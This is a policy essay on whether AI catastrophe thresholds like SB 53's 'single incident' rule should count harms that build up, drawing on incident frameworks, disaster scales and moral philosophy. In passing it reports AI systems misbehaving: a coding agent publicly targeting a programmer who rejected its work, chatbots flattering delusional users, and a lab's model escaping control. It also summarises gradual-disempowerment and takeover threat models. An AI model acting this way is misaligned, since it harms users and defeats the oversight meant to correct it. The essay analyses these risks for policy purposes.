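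A one percent yearly chance that AI enables a $120 billion cyberattack also has an expected harm of $1.2 billion a year. The two risks are equal under an expected-harm threshold, even though the small losses are nearly certain to reach that total each year and the cyberattack probably won't happen in any given year.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is one for public access through the developer's servers, less than one for restricted access, and potentially more than one if anyone can download the model. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore be on different sides of the threshold because they released them differently.

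Google DeepMind already defines its cyberattack threshold partly in these terms, as "additional expected harm at severe scale", according to the paper. But the method depends on good evidence, and the paper found too little to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Frequent harms such as fraud leave more data, which makes them easier to forecast than rare disasters.

### Ten AI incidents

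To find out whether rules for escalating AI incidents work in practice, Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of their own and tried it on ten cases. They drew on DORA and on international rules for reporting disease outbreaks, among other sources. Their framework asks eight questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the incident involve help with mass-casualty weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control? If so, it escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt.
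4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents within a set period? If so, assess them as a group.
5. Did it cause a recognized kind of harm, and was the harm at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, the framework escalates a case for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information, or discards it.

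| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate |
| An AI agent platform left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
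| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded a series of influence campaigns | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The Grok case is a good test of the fourth question. Thousands of users acting independently made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. One image might rate only level 2 or 3, but the framework let the researchers assess all the images together because they had a common root cause. The researchers grouped the chatbot conversations behind the psychological harm in the same way. This approach is much broader than SB 53's. It could also count the 3,000 unconnected criminals' scams together, because the same model helped with all of them.

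According to the paper, both cases then escalated because the combined harm was severe enough. But it also reports that both scored level 3 in several categories of harm and neither reached level 4 in any. The framework has no way to combine scores across categories, so under the researchers' own rules, neither case should have escalated through the severity test. Since both crossed borders, an alert would have been more consistent. Elsewhere the paper rates the Grok images at level 4 or 5 in aggregate, which contradicts the lower score.

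The test therefore shows that the framework can group scattered harms, but not that its severity scale can rate them once they are grouped. The scale has no good descriptions for distress, dependence or loss of dignity. A law that used the same approach would need a way to decide when a million small harms of this kind add up to a severe one.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have scored them differently. They discarded the school shooting because they saw AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. This is apparently the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and an assessor who believed the court filings about ChatGPT's role in it would have answered the first question differently.

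The researchers also tested the ten cases against their own framework, not against SB 53 or the AI Act. Their criticism that both laws assess incidents one at a time comes from reading the laws' texts, but it is still a fair description of SB 53.

### Setting a tolerance for ongoing harm

Grouping incidents doesn't solve the problem of a standing condition, meaning an ongoing harm with no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues point out that when such a harm is worldwide, it always meets their tests for spreading across borders. A rule based on those tests would either call for escalation constantly, so that people learned to ignore it, or never call for it.

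An alternative proposal is for a regulator to set a normal level of harm and a tolerance above it, and to act when harm rises beyond that tolerance. Financial firms already monitor fraud losses this way, because some fraud happens every day and only an unusual rise needs urgent attention. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

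Under the proposal, developers would first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things. They would then monitor those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set tolerances for changes such as a sudden spike or a sustained increase.

Such a system could detect changes that a count of deaths would miss. In the earlier example with 100 million users, a 1 percent rise in suicides was only slightly larger than typical random variation. Signs of distress are far more common. If about 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, typical random variation is only about 750 people. A 1 percent rise after a particular update would add 5,600, which would be easy to see. A warning sign isn't an injury, though, and investigators would still have to check whether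 the users had changed or only the software that flags them.

Developers hold most of the data but, as Gomez and colleagues note, have the least incentive to report what they find. Without common definitions, each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

A baseline can also hide harm that was there from the start. If a chatbot has worsened some users' delusions at a steady rate since its launch, that rate becomes the baseline, and only an increase sets off the alarm. The researchers partly address this by also suggesting fixed limits for particular kinds of harm. To set one, a regulator would have to decide how much harm is acceptable even when it isn't rising.

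## Is a catastrophe a sudden event or a total of harm?

Most laws that add up scattered harms don't call the total a catastrophe. Repeated computer crashes at a bank become a "major" incident under DORA, and small overcharges become a "substantial" injury under the FTC's policy. "Catastrophe" suggests something worse than either word. Whether 200 deaths in 200 homes could be a catastrophe therefore depends partly on what the word means.

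### Features that usually come together

A nerve agent attack in a subway station kills many people, happens suddenly and strikes one place. Nobody can undo the deaths, and the emergency services may be unable to cope. Familiar disasters tend to have all five features, so people can easily overlook that harm can have some of them without the others.

| Feature | Subway attack that kills 51 | 200 deaths in 200 homes | Weekend scam that takes $1.5 billion | Does the single-incident requirement test for it? |
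|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the thresholds do |
| Suddenness | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Concentration | In place and time | Neither | In time only | Partly |
| Irreversibility | Yes | Yes | Partly, since banks may recover some money | No |
| Overwhelms the response | Probably | No | Possibly | No |

In ordinary use, whether harms count as one "incident" seems to depend more on when they happen than where. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) puts the losses in the UK alone at an estimated $2 billion or more. Nearly everyone would call the outage one incident, although the computers were in many countries.

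The single-incident requirement does not depend on whether harm is permanent. An attack by a model that broke 51 people's legs would count if a broken leg is a serious injury, even if all the victims were walking again within a year. But 200 deaths spread across separate incidents may not count.

SB 53's threshold also ignores whether a community can cope with the harm. Fifty-one serious injuries would overwhelm a small town's only hospital but not the hospitals of Los Angeles, and the law treats the two cases alike. Slow harm can exceed a community's capacity too. If chatbots caused psychosis in 100,000 more people over a year, no single day would be an emergency, but psychiatric wards could be full for months.

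Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, separate two features of scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. They use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so their graph can't show a harm that is severe but easy to stop. Even so, the distinction shows why the single-incident requirement is odd, since a harm that continues for years because nobody can stop it is worse than one that ends in a day, but looks less like a single incident.

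### Disaster scales that count by event

Governments also count by event when they plan for emergencies. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), from the Department of Homeland Security, lists 23 kinds of "national-level events", from hurricanes to nuclear terrorism. The department included only events with "a distinct beginning and end". Like California's legislature, it kept deaths and dollars as separate measures.

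The UK's National Risk Register scores the impact of emergencies from 1 to 5. A "moderate" event, in the middle of the scale, can kill up to 200 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* describes the top level in an earlier edition. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has its own levels, and its "severe" level also requires a single incident, according to the DeepMind review's summary.

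| Scale and label | People harmed | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| US assessment, earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | No threshold | More than $100 million |
| US assessment, cyberattack on data | No threshold | $1 billion or more |
| US assessment, accidental food contamination | 100 or more hospitalized, with a response in several states | No threshold |
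| UK register, moderate | Up to 200 killed | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| UK NPSA, severe | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| UK register, catastrophic | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |

The UK would rate an event that killed 200 people as only "moderate" by its death toll, while 51 serious injuries can be catastrophic under California's SB 53. The California law clearly does not reserve the word for the very largest disasters, which makes it harder to argue that 200 scattered deaths are too few to qualify.

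Planners count by event because their lists help officials decide which emergency teams and supplies to have ready, and those do little about a problem like cancer. The choice has little to do with how much a death matters. The US department left out cancer and car accidents, which kill far more people than most of the events on its list. It explained that the presidential directive behind the assessment emphasized emergencies with defined beginnings and endpoints. It also left out persistent problems such as drug trafficking, though it called them important considerations for its work.

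British officials make the same division but keep a second list for chronic risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes acute risks as "discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response". Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and the guide gives the evolving impact of AI as an example. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of these, including fraud. It uses scenarios and maps how the risks affect one another, because the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for enduring problems. Officials responsible for an acute risk must also show how chronic risks could make it worse. SB 53 resembles the list of acute risks and has no counterpart to the chronic list.

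Even event-based lists include some scattered harm. The US assessment treats pandemic influenza as one event, although its victims would fall ill in separate homes over months and could number in the hundreds of thousands. A developer could argue that a pandemic differs from the 200 deaths because each infection leads to others, whereas one user's death doesn't normally cause the next. Contaminated food is a closer comparison. People in several states get sick separately, but investigators can trace the illnesses to one source with a definite start and end. The 60 deaths that followed a faulty update would fit that pattern much better than the other 140.

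### Time to correct course

Suddenness matters because it can leave no time to respond. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The AI agent's investment scam shows the same difference. The slow version takes $5 million a day for 300 days. If investigators stop it after 30 days, they prevent $1.35 billion of the $1.5 billion in losses. The weekend version may be over before most banks open on Monday, so the safeguards must be in place when the developer releases the model.

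*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this argument to whole societies. It may be too late to stop a takeover by AI systems, or by people using them, once it is apparent, and those responsible would resist any attempt to stop them. When harm is gradual, people can learn how it works and try remedies, perhaps with help from better AI than exists today. The author concludes that work on gradual risks can wait.

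In a 2025 paper on AI safety, quoted in the DeepMind review, Google DeepMind draws a related distinction by saying that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Its example is a self-driving car crash, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. That is a sensible way to classify one crash. But if a new kind of self-driving car caused 200 additional fatal crashes a year, those ordinary crashes would add up to an unusual increase in deaths.

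The argument from time also depends on somebody noticing the harm. The deaths linked to Robodebt didn't prompt either department to review the whole scheme, and the 140 extra suicides among 100 million chatbot users would barely show in the annual total. An unnoticed slow harm may go uncorrected for longer than a sudden one. Even when investigators find it, they can help only the later victims.

### Harm that builds until something breaks

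Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have a similar dispute about much larger harms. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that an existential catastrophe has to be a "single decisive event", not several events whose combined effect is terrible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and defends an alternative, the accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

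Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Hackers control networks of household devices, and surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets collapse, distrustful citizens riot, and governments can't coordinate because each has its own crisis. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

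In this scenario, the harms make each other worse. A society with stable markets and trusted institutions might suffer only a bad month from the same blackout. Someone who assessed the cyberattack without considering the earlier damage would badly underestimate its harm.

This supports the total view less than it seems to, because the scenario still ends with a sudden event. The attack on the power grids could be a single incident under SB 53 if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight. Kasirzadeh's argument also depends on harms that make a society fragile, which 200 separate deaths might not do. It shows that small harms can lead to a catastrophe, but not that their total is itself a catastrophe.

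Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The example given is COVID-19, a local outbreak that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is good evidence that damage can spread, but weak evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and proposes monitoring to detect critical thresholds, but doesn't say where those thresholds are.

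### Losing influence without any event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labor and thought, so they can't neglect people indefinitely. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

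If AI can do nearly all the work, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to companies that don't. People then lose their wages and much of their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. The companies that benefit can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed the change. Economic output could grow throughout. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, they can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

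*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, one that has no single agent or defining event. It suggests that much of the response would have to happen outside the AI systems, for example by making sure people can still afford what they need.

A rule that added up casualties would miss this until very late. People who lose influence haven't been injured, and future wages probably aren't property. The loss is also collective. One person's vote rarely decides anything even now, so the harm is visible only in citizens as a group.

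*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that everyone would lose power. Even without wages, owners of capital would receive income from it, and governments could tax any earnings of AI systems at more than 50 percent. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. The author therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. In these admittedly rough notes, the author guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is an important objection to the paper's conclusion, but the loss for people outside the small group in charge could still be large, slow and permanent.

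In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that even AI representatives completely loyal to their users might fail to solve cooperation problems. If countries in an arms race all had superhuman diplomats, the diplomats might compete to make irreversible commitments instead of reaching a settlement. The commenter isn't certain and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

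Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out people's resistance. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, but people also organize, protest and change the rules. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A gradual change could therefore provoke a sudden social conflict before AI becomes powerful enough to cause the predicted disaster. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the same changes would also weaken people's ability to resist.

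Both sides of this debate are discussing the fate of humanity, so it has limited relevance to a threshold of 51 people. Ord requires a decisive event because an existential catastrophe is "the point where we failed" as a species. An event that injures 51 people is unlikely to be that point, so Ord's definition does little to justify requiring a single incident at this scale.

### Can small harms add up to a great one?

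Moral philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can together be as bad as one terrible harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do it at once, however many millions are watching, because Jones's complaint should be compared with each viewer's separately, and no viewer has one nearly as strong.

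Alastair Norcross takes the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough headaches can outweigh a life. A large enough number of slightly less serious harms seems worse than one death, and an even larger number of slightly milder harms seems worse again. If this holds at every step down to headaches, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than one death. Norcross also points out that lower speed limits would save lives, yet most people accept some additional deaths so that millions of drivers can have shorter journeys. A defender of Scanlon could reply that drivers share both the risk and the benefit, while Jones suffers alone for other people's entertainment.

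Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a compromise, often called limited aggregation. Smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. The test is whether you could permissibly spare yourself the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. You may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to endure a headache. Enough lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. On this view, the right choice between two options can change when a third becomes available, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

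This dispute affects how to judge the scam that takes $500 from each of three million people. If most victims can easily afford the loss, Scanlon would deny that the total is comparable to 50 deaths, while Norcross could accept that it is. For victims who then can't pay their rent, the harm is more serious and might count for more under limited aggregation. Biased hiring raises the same problem, because one rejection may be a minor setback or may leave someone unemployed for a year.

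SB 53 faces the same dispute even though it requires a single incident. If the agent takes the $500 payments in one weekend, the statute adds them up and treats the billion-dollar total as a catastrophe, as it does 50 deaths. The total counts the same whether the money came from one rich owner or three million ordinary people. Doubts about adding up small losses would be a reason to change the property threshold, not to exclude the slower scam.

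Derek Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns small causes rather than small harms. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but after a thousand presses all the victims are in agony. Parfit concludes that the torturers act wrongly because of what they do together. Some philosophers question whether the presses are harmless, since at least some must make the pain worse if together they cause agony.

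Scanlon could also condemn the torturers, because each victim suffers greatly. The case is similar to that of a chatbot that flatters a delusional user for months. A thousand replies may help put the user in the hospital, even if no single reply makes a noticeable difference. Anyone who assessed each reply separately would miss a severe injury to one person.

### Separate deaths

The 200 deaths in 200 homes are much easier to add up than headaches or small losses of money. Someone who dies at home in March loses as much as someone who dies with 50 others in a subway station in June, so comparing the totals requires no judgment about how many minor harms equal a major one.

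A few philosophers doubt that even deaths can be added together. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argues that if you can save either one stranger or five, the larger number alone gives you no reason to save the five. But if Taurek is right, the casualty threshold makes little moral sense for a subway attack either.

Another approach is to consider each person's risk before the model is released. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 200 die, the average risk is one in 500,000, which many users might accept in return for the benefits. But a rare attack can also give each person a very small risk, so this approach doesn't favor the event view. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of enabling an attack that kills 2,000 people in a country of 330 million. The expected number of deaths is again 200, but the average risk per person is about one in 1.65 million. The chatbot's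 users may have chosen to take their risk, while the attack's victims may never have used the model. This difference in consent matters morally, but it doesn't depend on whether the deaths happen together.

A single event can still be worse than the same number of separate deaths. An attack that kills 51 of a village's 60 residents also destroys the village, and a public massacre can frighten millions of people who were nowhere near it. The Department of Homeland Security set no minimum damage for some events partly because their psychological impact could make them national emergencies even with few casualties. These additional harms are a reason to treat the attack as worse than its deaths alone would make it, but they don't make the 200 separate deaths any less serious.

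## Should frontier AI laws count harms that build up?

Someone can believe that 200 separate deaths are as bad as 200 deaths in one attack and still think SB 53 should cover only the attack, because legislators can deal with different dangers in different statutes. Supporters of the single-incident requirement therefore argue mostly about what makes a law workable, while critics focus mostly on what happens to the harms it leaves out.

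### One statute for one kind of risk

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, treats catastrophic risk as one of several problems with AI. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview published weeks after the bill became law, he said people were nervous about "the catastrophic risk that our legislation dealt with". He also listed other worries, including algorithmic discrimination, the rapid loss of jobs, and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. He praised colleagues who work on AI, including Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, the companion-chatbot law.

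Wiener had given a similar answer a year earlier, when Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed SB 1047. She wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Marcus quotes her letter in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* and reports Wiener's reply that SB 1047 was only one of many AI bills before the legislature. Marcus supported the bill but warned that legislators who passed it might be tempted to think they had taken care of AI.

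That hasn't happened in California, which enacted SB 243 in the same year as SB 53. Discrimination is a less encouraging example, as Frazier said in the same podcast that Colorado had repeatedly postponed its main AI act, which deals with discrimination, because officials couldn't work out how to implement it. Wiener himself complained that Congress still had no data privacy law, seven years after California passed one. So the argument that other bills will cover the other harms is fairly strong for California's legislature and much weaker for Congress.

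Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks is also weaker now that sudden dangers have real examples too. In July 2026, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the policy group Canary, discussed an attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a case of a lab's own model getting loose. Such cases don't make the slower harms any less real.

The critics CalMatters described also wanted the definition to cover disinformation and environmental damage. Like discrimination, these are not on SB 53's list of conduct, so the critics are asking for a longer list rather than a change in how harms are counted.

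### New abilities and old harms

Legislative staff gave another reason for the narrow definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on a report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. The committee's analysis says each item on the list used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to a description of a deadly pathogen, but a frontier model could guide them through making the pathogen.

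This is a good reason to have a list, but it doesn't explain the single-incident requirement. An agent that runs an investment scam by itself for 300 days also does something older technology couldn't. The 140 extra suicides in the example with 100 million users are, by definition, deaths that wouldn't have happened without the model.

The governor's report also compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The committee cited the comparison to explain why developers should have to publish their risk assessments. But smokers die separately over decades, not in a single incident, so if SB 53's definition had applied to cigarettes, a tobacco company could have left lung cancer out of its safety framework.

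### Clear rules and frightened employees

Defenders of the single-incident threshold can say that a developer needs to know in advance what it has to assess. Fifty people and a billion dollars are definite numbers. The Attorney General can also check whether a company published its framework without first proving that anyone was hurt.

The phrase "single incident" is less definite than the numerical thresholds that accompany it. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, calls the standard arbitrary, ambiguous and too high, and expects companies to interpret its qualifications in ways that narrow the law. A yearly total would be easier to apply in one respect, because nobody would have to decide whether an outage, a scam or a faulty update was one event.

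Luskin's main concern is whistleblowers. The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation, sets no monetary threshold for protecting people who report in good faith. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, sets no monetary threshold either and doesn't require a death. Luskin says employees under SB 53 would have to show more than a good-faith belief in a risk of this size. This is a high bar, though the statute doesn't require proof.

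The best reply is that employees have other protections. California law already forbids retaliation against people who report violations of law, and Luskin notes that fired workers can sue when a dismissal offends public policy. But Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that SB 53's whistleblower rules mattered because the existing whistleblower statute covers only violations, and some dangerous conduct is legal. That statute wouldn't cover an engineer who finds that a chatbot is making some users' psychosis worse but can't point to a broken law, and SB 53 protects the engineer only if the danger meets the definition.

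Legislators could fix this by giving whistleblowers a separate, lower threshold, without changing what developers must publish. The extra reports would go confidentially to the Attorney General or to managers, so a few weak ones would do little harm.

### What legislators will pass

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills through June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Wiener's two bills fit this pattern. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophes, and in his words "that didn't fly". SB 53 replaced liability with disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the requirements would formalize what the company and many of its competitors already did.

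A duty to assess scattered harm would ask for more, because companies now publish figures on users in distress only when they choose.

Members of Congress also seem to focus on sudden disasters. Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research organization. Representative Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Ted Cruz and other senators were preparing a bill. Cruz said its subject was "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", an even narrower scope than California's list.

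Still, feasibility is a weaker argument for this exact wording than for a modest law in general. The July 2025 text of SB 53, which covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", passed the Assembly committee 10–0. A legislator who wanted to restore that phrase would have to find out how much opposition it would face.

### When a safety report covers everything

A longer list of risks can make a safety report less useful. Suppose a developer's 100-page report gives 25 pages to each of four dangers. If those 100 pages had to cover 50 dangers, each would get two, and a weak test for bioweapons would be much easier to miss. Staff who work on one problem also have less time for others.

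This could easily happen if legislators removed both the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct. A popular model's bad recipes, mistaken advice about medicines and poor instructions for using a ladder might each eventually cause 51 serious injuries. The developer would have to write about all of them, and readers would learn little about which to worry about.

The argument is much weaker against changing only the counting rule. If the list stayed the same, the new material would be things like unsupervised thefts that together exceed a billion dollars in a year. The public would learn something important from that material, which would add perhaps one chapter to a report. Developers could also publish separate reports on separate subjects, as many companies do with their finances and environmental impact.

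### Anthropic's draft bill

The threshold became more controversial in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the definition, which includes the phrase "arising from a single incident".

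Stanciuc lists a bioweapon, a model escaping control, and a cyberattack as possible sources of the danger. If that list is complete, a model that stole a billion dollars in a weekend through false security warnings might not qualify. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the thresholds came directly from California law, so Stanciuc's summary may have left out the crimes listed in that law.

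Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said it would leave people less safe than doing nothing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would need no license, so they would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said the part that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A spokesperson also defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

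Little of this criticism concerns scattered harm. Mowshowitz complained of an "absurdly high bar", but Novara Media presents this as a response to two other conditions, that the threat be imminent and that no alternative could prevent it. Critics generally preferred the FRONTIER Act, which has the same 50-person threshold and single-incident requirement but would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without going to court first.

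Encode was also a sponsor of SB 53, and supporting the threshold there is consistent with attacking Anthropic's draft. SB 53 uses the definition to determine what a company has to study and disclose, so a harm that falls outside it merely goes unmentioned. Anthropic's draft also uses it to determine when the government may stop a dangerous product, and a threshold that is tolerable for disclosure can be far too high for that purpose.

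Suppose the Secretary learned that a chatbot was contributing to about four deaths a week, each in a different home. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk could still count as imminent after the deaths had begun. But the Secretary couldn't suspend the model under that bill, even after a year and 200 deaths, because the deaths probably don't come from a single incident or involve listed conduct. Anthropic's draft has the same gap.

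Cimino replied that the draft wouldn't free companies from liability or stop the government from using its other tools. This is important for scattered harm because a consumer protection agency might be the one to act on the four deaths a week. But Cimino's reply seems to conflict with Stanciuc's summary of the draft as barring any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, since it makes the Secretary's emergency power exclusive only for actions that rest on an imminent catastrophic risk, so the FTC could still go to court over an unfair practice. Cimino also conceded that it may be "time to re-evaluate thresholds", but didn't say whether that included the single-incident requirement.

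### What the FRONTIER Act weighs

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also have licensed verifiers judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, and *Congress moves at tech pace* puts their number at about five.

A hypothetical model has expected benefits of $100 billion a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $300 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $3 billion a year. It also contributes to $110 billion a year in scattered harm, through scams that people direct, bad advice and psychiatric illness. The model easily passes the bill's test, because its expected benefits exceed the $3 billion expected loss from catastrophe. If the verifier counted all the harms, they would exceed the benefits by $13 billion a year.

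The bill doesn't define "anticipated benefits", so a verifier could try to account for ordinary harms by subtracting them from the benefits, but a developer could still pass without reducing those harms. A chatbot that comforts a million users and makes a thousand seriously ill arguably has a smaller benefit than one that only comforts people. But if a model's net benefit was $1 billion and its catastrophic risk was $3 billion, the developer could pass by making the catastrophe less likely, without doing anything about ordinary harms such as scams. The verifier's job is to assess how the developer mitigates catastrophic risk, which doesn't include preventing ordinary fraud.

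Adding scattered harms to the balance might also achieve less than critics hope. If those harms came to $20 billion instead of $110 billion, the model would pass whether or not they were counted. The developer could then decline to install a $10 million safeguard that would prevent $1 billion of the fraud, because the model's benefits would already outweigh its harms. A rule requiring every safeguard worth its cost would help the victims more than a comparison of totals. The same criticism applies to the way the bill treats catastrophes.

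Defenders can answer that other laws cover scattered harm, and the bill leaves much of that law in place. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate how businesses use AI through consumer protection and civil rights law, and protect children from chatbots.

However, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and it lists a material failure of a safety mitigation as one example. That wording isn't limited to catastrophes, so if a state told developers to report every adult suicide linked to their chatbots, a company could argue that federal law overrides the rule. The state might reply that it was regulating the company as the operator of a chatbot, which the bill permits within limits, but it's unclear who would win. For adults, at least, the bill could leave scattered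 harms out of the federal system and make it harder for states to find out about them.

### How a wider federal definition could backfire

Widening the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is the obvious way to include harm that builds up, but it would also widen the limits that the definition places on other people's powers.

The bill overrides new state rules that make developers disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A state could probably still require disclosures about fraud or users' mental health, but it would lose that power if Congress redefined those as catastrophic risks. The FTC might also face an argument that only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model over a long-running scam. Licensed verifiers are immune from most lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk, so a wider definition would prevent more victims from suing a verifier for careless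 work.

These effects might be acceptable if the federal duties were strong. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill has no severability clause tying its duties to its limits on the states. The post warns that a court could strike down the disclosure duties as a violation of free speech and leave the limits in place. People harmed by scattered fraud could then have less protection than if Congress had left the definition alone.

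State legislators face fewer of these problems. SB 53 already overrides local rules on catastrophic risk, so widening its definition of that risk would mainly take power from California's cities and counties.

### Four ways to count

Earlier bills and proposals offer three alternatives to "a single incident". The 300-day scam and a new example are useful tests of them. Suppose 30 people who don't know one another each launch an agent based on the same model and then leave it alone. Each agent steals $40 million over the year, for a total of $1.2 billion.

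The first four rows of the table keep SB 53's thresholds and list of conduct and change only how harms are counted. The last row leaves the definition unchanged and adds a separate duty.

| Wording | Fraud | Mental-health harm | Discrimination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A single incident" | Covers a weekend scam; probably not the 300-day scam or the 30 agents | Almost nothing, because the conduct is rarely listed | Nothing | Nobody has defined "incident" |
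| "A single incident or multiple related incidents" | Adds the 300-day scam; the 30 agents are doubtful | Could combine injuries from one fault, if the conduct is listed | Nothing | Vague about how closely incidents must be related |
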